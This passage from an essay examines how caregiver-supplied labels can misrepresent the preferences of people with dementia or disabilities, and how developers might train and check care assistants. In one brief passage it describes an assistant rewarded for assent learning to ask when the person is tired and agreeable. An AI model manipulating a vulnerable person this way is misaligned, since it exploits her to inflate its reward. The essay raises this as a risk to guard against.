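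*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes extensions of the method for uneven samples. These extensions assume that whether a case gets a direct answer depends only on things the researcher has recorded, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. If Ruth answers one in ten evening questions, the developer can count each of those answers ten times. This still misleads if she answers only on her good evenings and nobody has recorded which those are, and weighting can't help if she never answers in the evening.

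*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with software that sorts pictures of clothes and must also handle pictures rotated by 20 degrees. The researchers wanted to estimate its errors to a set precision, given an assumed limit on how much the two kinds of picture could differ. They never reached that precision with labels for upright pictures alone, however many they used, but they did with labels for both kinds. For Ruth, a few evening answers would probably be more useful than another month of morning answers.

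### Measuring projection

An overlap sample shows that Anna leans, but not whether she leans towards her own tastes. The psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny developed the truth and bias model for questions of this kind. It needs three ratings of each item: Ruth's own, Anna's prediction of Ruth's, and what Anna would want for herself. The developer then fits a regression:

prediction − M = b + t × (Ruth's rating − M) + k × (Anna's own rating − M)

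M is Ruth's average rating. The number t measures how closely Anna's predictions follow Ruth's real ratings, and k measures how closely they follow Anna's own. The number b is how much Anna overestimates Ruth's rating when both women's own ratings equal M. A perfect predictor would have t = 1, k = 0 and b = 0.

Suppose Ruth and Anna rate 40 activities from 1 to 5, M is 3, and the regression gives b = 0.5, t = 0.3 and k = 0.5. Ruth gives an afternoon alone a 5 and Anna gives it a 1. Under the model, Anna would predict that her mother's rating is 3 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3.1, so she would think Ruth was lukewarm about one of her favourite activities. *Are you tired of “us?”* applied the same model to couples, who rated how bored they were with their relationship and how bored they thought their partner was.

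Correlations from the study in which relatives ranked 47 statements about the end of life give a rough estimate of how much real families rely on their own priorities when predicting a relative's. With all the rankings on a common scale, the predictor's own ranking has a weight of about 0.61 and the relative's real ranking about 0.20, so people in the study relied on their own priorities about three times as much as on anything specific they knew about the relative.

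The model works only if the two people differ. If Anna's ratings correlated with Ruth's at 0.95, the margins of error on t and k would be about three times as wide as if the ratings were unrelated, because the same predictions could come from knowledge or from projection. Noise in Ruth's ratings also makes k too high, insofar as mother and daughter have similar lasting tastes. If Ruth rates an afternoon alone by how she feels that minute, her rating is a poor measure of her lasting taste, and Anna's own ratings supply some of the missing information. Averaging two or three of Ruth's ratings of each activity reduces this error. Collecting Anna's own ratings and her predictions on different days also helps, because she then can't easily repeat one as the other.

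### Asking for a prediction and a wish

Anna may know that she and her mother disagree. The app can check this without involving Ruth by asking Anna both the prediction question and the wish question about the same pair. If her two answers differ on most of the pairs about cameras but on almost none about drinks, the developer knows that her taps about cameras are less likely to express what she believes her mother wants.

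A few answers from Ruth let us divide the gap between mother and daughter into two parts. In the earlier camera example, Anna taps for the camera 73% of the time and Ruth would choose it 12% of the time, a gap of 61 points. Suppose Anna predicts that Ruth would choose it 40% of the time. Then Anna knows about 33 points of the gap, and the other 28 come from misjudging what her mother would choose. Telling Anna what Ruth says might reduce the 28 points but would probably do little about the 33.

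If Anna assumes that her mother shares her tastes, her two answers will match, and both may be wrong. What she wants may also distort her prediction, much as wanting a camera may have kept some of Berridge and Wetle's interviewees from seeing their mothers' objections. So matching answers are weak evidence that Anna and Ruth agree, but differing answers are fairly good evidence that they don't, because Anna has little reason to invent a disagreement.

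### When someone else starts answering

Sometimes the person who answers changes for reasons unrelated to research, and existing records from before and after the change can then serve as evidence. In the American nursing-home records that Block and Roberts examined, nearly 13,800 residents resumed answering for themselves during 2019, about two thirds taking over from family and the rest from staff. They also found that the preferences reported as important varied with who was reporting.

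The relatives and staff may still have been right. Cognition had worsened in residents who stopped answering for themselves and improved in those who resumed, so their preferences may have changed too. A woman who has recovered from an infection may care more about choosing her clothes than she did while she was ill, so her daughter's earlier answers could have been accurate.

Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by comparing residents like her with residents whose cognition improved as much but who answered for themselves both times. If the share who call choosing their own clothes very important rose by 15 percentage points among residents who took over answering from family, and by 4 points in the comparison group, about 11 points would probably come from the change of respondent. Because the comparison needs many residents, it can reveal a bias common among families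 but not whether a particular daughter has it.

Smaller changes of the same kind will happen in Ruth's home. Anna goes on holiday and her brother Peter taps the answers for two weeks, or Ruth answers for herself again after a bad month. If the rate of yes answers about monitoring drops from 70% to 30% on the day Peter takes over and rises again when Anna returns, Ruth's wishes are unlikely to have changed twice on those dates, but the drop doesn't show which of her children is closer to what she wants.

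### Signs of assent and refusal

People who can't answer questions can still accept or resist what others do to them. Anglia Ruskin University's *Study investigates non-verbal signs of resistance* describes research by Clare Nicholson, Mick Finlay and Steven Stagg at a residential home and a day centre in the UK. Over a year, the researchers took notes and filmed people with severe and profound intellectual disabilities during meals, art, music and physiotherapy. People resisted by turning their head or looking away, dropping a paintbrush, pushing things away, pretending to be asleep, or dragging their feet to slow their wheelchair.

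Staff often carried on regardless, or completed the activity for the person. The researchers suggest that some missed the signs, while others wanted people to take part as much as possible or had a schedule to keep. When staff did not respond, people sometimes went on to hit their own faces, thrash in their wheelchairs or dig their fingernails into their hands. The study covered only two sites, so it can't show how common this is elsewhere. But a care record from such a place might say that a man took part in painting four times a week, and a model trained on it would learn that he likes to paint.

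A developer can compare such signs with the caregiver's feedback. If Anna taps for an evening check-in call but Ruth walks out of the kitchen during most of the calls, the developer has reason to doubt that Anna's taps reflect Ruth's preferences.

Interpreting signs can become circular when a caregiver reads a sign according to what they already believe the person wants, so that it seems to confirm the belief. If Anna thinks her mother, Ruth, enjoys the calls, she may conclude that Ruth leaves the room because she is restless in the evenings. Researchers can make the same mistake. Saying that the man was pretending to be asleep is already an interpretation, and a care worker who thought he was tired would have described the same closed eyes differently.

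The developer can decide in advance which acts count as refusal, and give the recordings to a coder who doesn't know what Anna predicted. Better still, the developer can give the person control over something, so that the test depends less on anyone's reading of a gesture. Suppose a man who doesn't speak has a large switch. If he presses it in 14 of 20 sessions when it plays music, and in 5 of 20 when it makes the same click but plays nothing, he probably wants the music.

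A lack of resistance is harder to interpret, because someone whose refusals never had any effect may have stopped refusing. A quiet person could be content or could have given up. Even when someone does refuse, as Ruth did with the tea towel over the camera, the reason is seldom clear.

### Information tests and facilitated communication

When a caregiver helps the person produce an answer instead of supplying one, a simple test can show whose answer it is. A researcher shows each of them something the other can't see, then asks the person to describe what they were shown. If the answer describes something only one of them saw, it came from that one.

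Tests like this exposed facilitated communication, which spread in the 1980s and 1990s as a way for people with autism or intellectual disabilities to type. A facilitator holds the person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. Children thought to be severely disabled seemed to write fluent sentences, and many parents and teachers believed they were hearing from these children for the first time.

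Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 most competent users in one institution's autism programme, together with nine facilitators. The user and facilitator each looked at a picture, and the user then typed what it showed. When the pictures differed, the only pictures named correctly were those the facilitator had seen. Eberlin and colleagues (1993) found that none of 21 people showed unexpected literacy when the facilitator could not see or hear the questions, even after 20 hours of training.

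To address the possible objection that such studies had picked the wrong people, *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) tested every pupil who used the method at the two schools in a Finnish city that were known to use it regularly. The 11 children had used it for one to three years, and staff judged from their typing that six of them had normal or even superior intelligence. The typed answer was correct in 81 of 100 attempts when the facilitator knew the right answer, but correct or partly correct in only 3 of 190 when the facilitator did not.

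The wrong answers are just as informative. In one task, child and facilitator each read a slip of paper, and in 72 trials the slips carried different words. The typed answer contained the facilitator's word in 35 of these trials and at least part of the child's word in two. In another task, the children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". No answer mentioned a rabbit, but one was "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night". While the facilitators had their eyes closed, the researcher secretly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, and the others went on typing on the blank side.

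In tests by Saloviita and colleagues, the children named the same familiar objects correctly 83% of the time when the facilitator could see the objects and 2% of the time when the facilitator's eyes were closed. Defenders of the method say that testing makes users anxious and that users may struggle to find an exact word on demand. The researchers had tried to allow for this by having the schools' own speech therapist run the tests, mostly in her usual therapy room, and accept approximate answers. Anxiety could explain the results only if it set in whenever the facilitator lacked the answer and also made the children type words that only the facilitator had read, which is very hard to believe.

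According to research that Saloviita and colleagues cite, facilitators in facilitated communication unknowingly produce the messages through small movements, and are surprised to learn that the messages are their own. A caregiver can therefore be devoted, experienced and certain even when what she reports comes entirely from herself.

The children gave signs of their own, so the test results do not show that they had nothing to say. Eight of the ten children who tried it could point, without help, to all ten pictures that the researcher named, yet none of them used pictures to express themselves at school. Two could read and write short words on their own, and facilitation made them worse at it. One boy could write his name with a pen, but with a facilitator whose eyes were closed he typed "gåujy". Four of the 11 children sometimes resisted the procedure by force or by spitting and kicking.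 Facilitation was supposed to let the children speak, but it may have drawn attention away from these signs.

Newer versions, such as the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, are now spreading. In these, the helper holds the letter board and gives prompts but doesn't touch the person. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that a new review led by Ralf Schlosser, an expert on communication aids, found 5,856 published studies mentioning these methods and none that adequately tested who wrote the messages. In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser recommends that people stop using the methods until independent studies show that they work.

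The psychologist Vikram Jaswal objects that the review's criteria were too narrow because they excluded evidence such as eye-tracking. His study *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* recorded where letterboard users looked while they spelled. It concludes that following the assistant's cues could not explain the speed, accuracy and timing with which users looked at and pointed to letters. This is better evidence than fluent typing alone, and it counts against the idea that the assistant cues every letter. But the assistants knew the questions and could have had an answer in mind, so the study lacks the one condition that would separate the user's knowledge from the assistant's.

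*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* has a similar limit. It found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in texts typed with physical support, but acknowledges that this doesn't settle who supplied the content. David Amaral, a journal editor and psychiatry professor quoted by The Transmitter, thinks some autistic people may benefit from facilitated methods, especially those who go on to spell independently. He calls message-passing tests a very reasonable strategy, as long as researchers test enough people to see for whom a method works. That seems right. The failure of 11 Finnish children doesn't prove that another child would fail, but a family can test their own child in an afternoon.

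Developers can adapt the idea for other caregiver labels. Suppose Anna labels the moods of her mother, Ruth. The developer could show Anna ten silent clips of Ruth listening to the radio, some with a programme Ruth had picked and some with one she had turned down, and ask her which are which. Anna would get about five right by guessing, and nine or more only about 1% of the time. If she gets five, she has probably been judging Ruth's mood from the situation rather than from her face.

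The same approach works on a device. If a communication aid takes the time of day into account, the developer can replay a girl's recorded movement with the clock set to noon and then to three o'clock. If the aid's answer changes from "hungry" to "bored", it depends heavily on the clock.

Information tests show only who supplied a fact. A helper might correctly pass on the name of every picture and still soften the person's complaint about her.

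### Disagreement among caregivers

If Ruth can't answer, the developer can at least compare Anna's answers with those of other people who know Ruth. The psychologist Andres De Los Reyes argues that when parents and teachers describe the same child differently, it is often because the child behaves differently in different settings. The same may be true of adults. Anna sees her mother on Sunday afternoons and the night carer sees her at three in the morning, so they could disagree about whether Ruth likes company and both be right. The average of their answers would then not describe Ruth accurately at either time.

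The developer can show both caregivers the same recording of Ruth to find out whether they disagree because they see her in different settings or because they interpret her differently. If they agree about the recording, she probably behaves differently in the settings where each of them sees her. If they disagree about the recording too, at least one of them is misreading her.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* explores how to correct an analysis using several imperfect measurements when no true answers exist. A simple version of the idea works with three caregivers. If their mistakes are independent, and each is as likely to mistake a yes for a no as the reverse, then for any two of them

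2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

where a and b are the shares of answers that each gets right. Three caregivers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Suppose Anna and Peter agree on 62% of questions, Anna and the care worker on 74%, and Peter and the care worker on 66%. The equations then give accuracies of 80% for Anna, 70% for Peter and 90% for the care worker, without a single answer from Ruth.

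The result depends on the independence assumption. Suppose those accuracies are correct, but Anna and Peter share a bias towards safety, which raises their agreement from 62% to 80%. The same equations then give the following estimates.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are independent | Estimate if Anna and Peter share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Peter | 70% | 70% | 82% |
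| Care worker | 90% | 90% | 75% |

The care worker, who understands Ruth best, now looks like the least reliable of the three. No one could detect this mistake from the caregivers' answers alone. Disagreement between caregivers is therefore most useful for deciding which questions to ask Ruth, and their agreement doesn't remove the need to ask her.

### A monitoring plan for Ruth

Ruth can still answer many questions, so her developer can combine most of these methods:

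1. Before tuning starts, the developer divides the assistant's decisions into six topics, such as drinks, outings and monitoring, and records at what times of day Ruth can answer questions about each.
2. The kitchen voice asks Ruth about four pairs a day. It chooses them at random within each topic, with extra ones in the evening, and the developer records each pair's chance of selection. Ruth can say that she doesn't mind either way, or that she doesn't want to be asked. One question in ten is a repeat with the options reversed.
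3. Anna answers the same pairs without seeing Ruth's replies. The app asks her for a prediction and a wish, in random order. Every few months, it also asks what she would want for herself.
4. The assistant notes when Ruth covers a sensor, switches off the speaker or leaves during a reminder. It adds no new sensors for this purpose, since they would increase the monitoring she may object to. Someone who hasn't seen Anna's answers decides which of these events count as refusals.
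5. When Peter or a care worker takes over, they answer some of the pairs that Anna has answered.

Every month, the developer compares Ruth's answers with Anna's predictions and wishes, topic by topic. With 20 answers on a topic and a usual disagreement rate of 32%, the developer would expect about six disagreements. A reasonable rule is to look more closely at any topic with 11 or more, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time at the usual rate. If the real rate had risen to 60%, this rule would detect it in about three months out of four. Six topics would produce a false alarm roughly one month in six, so the developer should respond to an alarm by first asking Ruth more questions on that topic, before anyone changes the assistant.

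The plan will become less reliable as Ruth's dementia progresses. If she stops answering evening questions in June, a correction based on her answers from March gradually becomes a guess, because she may have changed since then. The developer should record when each correction was last checked against her responses and stop treating old ones as current.

For some people, no such plan is possible. A woman may never have used words, make no choices that anyone can test, and have only one expressive sign, a hum that her whole family takes for pleasure. She can't contribute to an overlap sample, so a regression has no true answers to work with. Her mother's predictions of what she wants may perfectly match her mother's own wishes. Her relatives agree because they learned to interpret the hum from one another.

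These data would look the same if her hum meant discomfort. Her family could be misreading her anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time, and neither more labels nor better statistics would narrow that range. The 68% figure from surrogate studies can't be used instead, because it comes from patients who could state their own preferences. A developer can honestly report only that the error rate is unknown, and keep looking for something the person can control herself, such as a switch that turns the music off.

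## Whose preferences the system should follow

Suppose the developer's monthly check shows that Anna's taps about monitoring differ from Ruth's answers more than half the time. The developer still has to decide what to train the assistant on. Ruth's answers alone won't be enough, because she can't answer every question. She may also not always understand what is at stake, and Anna may be entitled to settle some of these matters herself.

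### Five possible targets

A training target is what a high score is meant to represent. The developer could choose Anna's wishes, Ruth's predicted choice, Ruth's present wishes, Ruth's interests, or a rule that selects among these depending on the decision.

| Target | Data it needs | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver's wishes | Anna's taps | To Anna: "Which of these do you want the assistant to do?" |
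| The person's predicted choice | Anna's predictions, checked against choices Ruth has made | To Anna: "Which of these would your mother choose if she understood both?" |
| The person's present expressed wishes | Ruth's answers, and records of what she accepts and resists | To Ruth: "Shall I remind you again, or leave it?" |
| The person's interests | Records of her health, mood and activities, judged by several people | To each judge: "Which of these is better for her, all things considered?" |
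| A rule that varies with the case | All of the above, plus a record of which decisions she can make | A different question for each kind of decision |

Anna's app currently trains the assistant on her wishes. This is easy to do, and it gives a say to the person who does most of the caregiving. But the score includes nothing about her mother, Ruth, so the assistant could satisfy Anna completely while making Ruth miserable.

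Training on Ruth's predicted choices bases the score on her preferences, but the predictions can differ from what she actually chooses. If she says no to a check-in call and the model gives a 90% chance that she would want one, an assistant that follows the prediction calls anyway, overruling her decision.

Following Ruth's present wishes avoids that problem, but she may refuse a tablet because it tastes bitter, without understanding that it treats her infection. Training can make this worse, since an assistant rewarded whenever she says yes may learn to ask when she is tired and agreeable.

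An assistant that aimed to serve Ruth's interests would keep offering the tablet. But somebody has to judge what is good for her, and the developer has no correct answers to check those judgments against.

A rule that varies with the case could look like this:

1. If the person has capacity for a decision, she makes it, with any help she needs to communicate.
2. If she has lost capacity for it, the assistant follows her present wishes in everyday matters. In weightier ones, whoever has legal authority decides, guided by what she would choose.
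3. If she never had capacity, or nobody knows enough to predict her choice, the assistant aims at her interests and treats her reactions as the main evidence about them.
4. For a young child, the assistant aims at the child's interests and the parents decide, but the child's own wishes count for more each year.

The weak point of this rule is how decisions are sorted. Anna would no longer have to show that Ruth wants a camera, only that cameras are a weighty matter for which Ruth lacks capacity. Someone other than Anna should therefore sort the decisions before a dispute arises. With that safeguard, the rule seems better than any single target, since each of those would serve some people very badly.

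### Evidence and authority

Anna can act as a witness, telling the assistant what Ruth wants, or as a decision-maker, settling what will happen. The developer can measure how often her reports are right, but their accuracy doesn't show whether she is entitled to decide.

The person with the right to decide for someone isn't always the person who best knows what they want. Ruth may have given Anna power of attorney even though Anna guesses her wishes poorly. The night carer who has seen the camera's light frighten Ruth is an excellent witness to how she feels about it, but has no right to decide whether the camera stays.

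Surrogates told Howard and colleagues that surrogates should decide whether to use a preference predictor, because they carry the responsibility. This is a claim to authority, and evidence that a predictor is more accurate doesn't refute it, since even a program that was right 95% of the time would not gain a right to decide. But bearing responsibility doesn't make anyone a better judge of what the patient wants.

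Patients can also hand over authority knowingly. Ruth might know that Anna fusses and still choose her because she trusts her. Howard and colleagues suggest that advance directives could record how a patient wants decisions made, as well as which treatments she wants. They also suggest that doctors encourage patients and surrogates to discuss whether the surrogate should go by the patient's likely choice, her best interests or the surrogate's own preferences. If the two can't agree, the patient should consider naming someone else. Ruth could have the same conversation about her assistant while she is still able to.

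An ordinary tap mixes the two roles. Suppose Anna taps to approve a kitchen camera because her mother, Ruth, is unsteady on a new medicine, and Anna has decided to put up with Ruth's objections for two weeks. Training loses the two-week limit and the fact that Ruth objected, and treats the tap as evidence that the camera is good in general. The reward model then lowers its estimate of how much privacy matters, and the assistant becomes more likely to suggest a bedroom sensor, which Anna never considered.

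The developer should therefore collect and store caregivers' predictions of what the person would choose separately from decisions the caregivers make themselves. Anna's answer to "Which would your mother choose?" belongs in the training data, along with an estimate of how often such answers are wrong. Her decision about the camera belongs in the settings, with her name, her reason, its scope and an expiry date. If Anna and Peter give different predictions, the developer can weight them by accuracy, but if they make different decisions, averaging makes no sense and someone has to establish which of them has the authority to decide.

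### When one mistake is worse than the other

Even good evidence leaves some doubt about whether Ruth would accept a behaviour. What the assistant should do then depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that she would accept, A the cost of wrongly acting and H the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and holding back has an expected cost of p × H. Acting is the better choice only if

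p > A / (A + H)

Suppose that turning on a camera Ruth doesn't want is three times as bad as leaving off one she would accept, so that A is 3 and H is 1. The threshold is then 75%, so a prediction with a 68% chance of being right, the average for surrogates, is not enough. Acting on it would cause an expected harm of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for holding back. For a reminder to drink on a hot day, leaving out a reminder she would accept might be three times as bad as giving one she doesn't want. The threshold would then be 25%, and the same prediction would be enough.

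The assistant can also ask Ruth. If her answer were certain to be right, asking would remove the expected loss of 0.68. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, asking still reduces the loss to about 0.16. So asking is worthwhile unless the bother to her is greater than about half a point.

A developer can misuse this rule by putting in the wrong probability. The rate at which Anna taps for the camera is not the chance that Ruth would accept it. Anna's average accuracy over all topics is also unsafe to use if she predicts Ruth's choices well for drinks but badly for monitoring.

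The other is to adjust the costs until the rule gives the desired answer. If Anna sets the costs, her worry about falls will affect the threshold even though the developer has removed it from the labels. The developer should fix the costs for each topic in advance and base them partly on how much Ruth says she would mind.

### Four cases

Ruth agreed to cameras three years ago, but she now hangs a tea towel over the one in the kitchen. An assistant that followed Anna's wishes would ask someone to take the towel down. One that followed Ruth's predicted choice might do the same if its data came mostly from when she agreed. Under the varying rule, the developer first finds out whether Ruth can decide about the camera. If she can explain, in whatever words she has, that she doesn't want to be seen, the camera is turned off.

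If she can't, the towel is still evidence. Suppose the developer had estimated a 68% chance that she accepts the camera, and that people who accept a camera cover it 10% of the time, perhaps because the light annoys them, while people who don't accept it cover it 60% of the time. Once she has covered it, the chance that she accepts it falls to 26%, far below the 75% threshold.

But if Ruth recently lay on the floor for hours after a fall, wrongly leaving the camera off might be the worse mistake. If the weights on the two mistakes are reversed, the threshold is 25%, and 26% just passes. Because the result depends so heavily on these weights, there is good reason to look for another option, such as an alarm button that Ruth wears and presses herself. If Anna has the legal authority and still wants the camera, she should record that as her own decision, and it should not enter the training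 data as Ruth's preference.

The second case is a woman of 58 who has aphasia after a stroke but still has full capacity to make decisions. Her husband rates what her assistant does. The assistant should follow her present wishes and use his knowledge only to work out what she means. It could ask him which of four pictures she was probably trying to point to, then show her that picture and wait for a nod. Even if a model gave a 95% chance that she would let him read her messages, the assistant should ask her, since she can answer and asking takes little effort.

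The third is a nonspeaking six-year-old boy who uses a communication aid that his mother trains. She has authority over much of his life, and choices about matters such as bedtime or therapy should serve his interests. But she has no authority over what he means, so if he asks for a third biscuit, she can refuse it but can't decide that he didn't ask.

A single rating would confuse whether the aid understood the person with whether the caregiver approves of his request. If she marks the aid's output "biscuit" as bad because she doesn't want him to have any more, the aid learns to stop voicing the request. The app should instead ask her what she thinks he was saying, and let her refuse him herself. He then keeps his means of asking, which he will need for more important things.

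The fourth is a man of 40 with a profound intellectual disability who has never had capacity to make large decisions. The system should serve his interests, and the main evidence of these is his reactions, which his sister labels. Nobody knows how often her labels are right, so the developer can at best give a range for any probability.

The assistant can sometimes decide what to do from only a rough range for a probability. Suppose a man's sister thinks his new grimace means pain, and the chance that she is right is somewhere between 20% and 90%. If missing real pain is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit from a nurse, the assistant should call the nurse whenever the chance of pain is above 10%, so it should call here. Now suppose the question is whether to move him to a new day centre. The chance that he would be better off there is also between 20% and 90%, but it must be above 75%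 to justify the move. Because 75% falls within the range, it is sensible to arrange a short trial visit first and have someone watch how he responds.

### What developers' documents say about people who are not the user

Ruth's assistant would probably run on a general model from a large company, so that company's rules about whom its model serves would also affect her. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. It defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, currently Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Claude should also give weight to other people's interests, but not to their instructions.

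Under this scheme, Ruth is a user when she speaks to the kitchen voice assistant, with a user's right to make decisions within her own life, but a third party when Anna types a question about her. The definition of a principal assumes that the person who gives instructions is also the one Claude acts for. In Ruth's home, Anna gives many of the instructions, but the assistant is supposed to act for Ruth.

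Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. For example, they say that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. This is reasonable when two people haggle over a car, but it is not enough for Ruth, who needs somebody to represent her. The company behind her assistant could instruct the model to act for Ruth. It could also stop her from turning off her reminders, because businesses may restrict users from changing Claude's behaviour. But users have some entitlements that a business cannot override.

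OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for its models, set the goal of aligning models with the needs of users and developers. For other people, it mainly required that the models not seriously harm them. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. One of them is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This gives Ruth more than protection from serious harm, but the foundation is still faithfulness to human intent, and developers and users still direct the model's work.

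Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but reports that users can now explicitly override the principle about controlling side effects, which was previously fixed. If the effect on Ruth counted as a side effect of Anna's request, Anna might be able to waive that protection, though OpenAI's firm safety limits would still apply.

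A passage that Mowshowitz quotes comes close to distinguishing evidence from authority. According to the passage, the model may help a user reflect but should not treat its forecast of what she will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". Ruth needs the same protection when Anna is the user and forecasts what Ruth will choose.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends tying models to instructions by arguing that if the company trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. This is a good argument against an assistant that overrules Anna with a company's idea of a good old age, but a much weaker one against listening to Ruth, because her refusal is her own wish and not OpenAI's moral opinion.

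### Are preferences the right target at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) compares options for what an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests. Gabriel points out that people sometimes prefer what harms them and that they have preferences about how others live. Almost everything Anna taps is a preference about how someone else lives. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral views could accept as fair.

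In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that some values can't be reduced to one scale. They think an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help negotiate those standards.

Written rules are attractive for a care assistant. A good care worker takes instructions from a daughter about the shopping but won't film the mother in the bath even if the daughter asks, and doesn't need to estimate a probability to decide this. OpenAI gives a related reason for publishing written rules. It says intelligence alone doesn't settle ethical trade-offs, and people need something concrete to debate.

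But if families and care companies negotiated these standards, people like Ruth would have little say, and existing norms of care already favour safety in the nursing homes that van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues reviewed. People with early dementia and people who use communication aids can take part in such negotiations, so developers have no excuse for leaving them out. Standards also don't determine everyday choices, such as whether Ruth should have company this afternoon, so the assistant would still need to know what she likes. Role standards therefore work better as limits on what anyone may ask of the assistant than as a replacement for Ruth's preferences.

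### The caregiver's own claims

So far Anna's interests have appeared mainly as a source of error in her labels, but the assistant also affects her life. It can save her a trip across town or wake her at three in the morning. In a study that Howard and colleagues cite, nearly 82% of relatives who had made end-of-life decisions for someone in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder. Looking after Ruth day to day is less harrowing, but it can go on for years.

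The case for counting Anna's interests openly has three premises:

1. Her interests matter in their own right, and not only because Ruth would suffer if Anna became exhausted.
2. If the developer has no place for them, they will still affect the assistant through her taps.
3. An influence that everyone can see is easier to limit and dispute than a hidden one.

Many of the people served would probably accept the first premise. Howard and colleagues report that patients have three main goals for decisions made on their behalf: sparing their families, getting the treatment they want, and keeping their families involved. Mishra and colleagues also accept that a caregiver's concerns about cost, fear or inconvenience may be legitimate even when the care she asks for is wrong for the patient.

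To count Anna's interests openly, the app could ask her, "How would this affect you?", and keep the answers apart from her predictions about Ruth. The assistant would then maximise

Ruth's score + w × Anna's score

where w is a published weight. Suppose a kitchen camera and a door sensor would each spare Anna worry worth 4 points to her. The camera scores −2 for Ruth, and she is indifferent to the sensor, which scores 0. With w at 0.25, the camera's total is −1 and the sensor's is +1, so Anna gets the sensor but not the camera. Her interests decide the matter where Ruth doesn't mind, and lose where Ruth minds a good deal.

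Ding and colleagues use explicit weights to decide whose true preferences to collect when a developer can't collect everyone's. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget would cover every group's minimum needs, and that suitable weights can prevent this. A company with thousands of customers could use such weights to make sure it collects enough direct answers from the people whose preferences caregivers predict worst.

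Including w risks counting Anna's interests twice, once through w and again through her predictions, which already favour her. Ruth is also poorly placed to bargain over w, and in the example any weight above 0.5 would favour the camera. There is also no neutral way to compare a point of Anna's relief with a point of Ruth's discomfort. These are reasons to keep w small, to check Anna's predictions against Ruth's answers, and to rule out some intrusions whatever the total. They aren't reasons to leave w out, because a developer who omits it still gives Anna's interests some weight through her predictions, without knowing how much.

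Asking Anna for her reasons can also uncover solutions that her taps alone would not. If the developer knows only that she keeps choosing the camera, they have to choose between her wishes and her mother's. If she explains that she lies awake wondering whether Ruth got up safely, the assistant could offer Ruth a button by the kettle that sends Anna a good-morning message. Anna would get the reassurance she wanted from the camera, and Ruth would decide each day whether to send the message.
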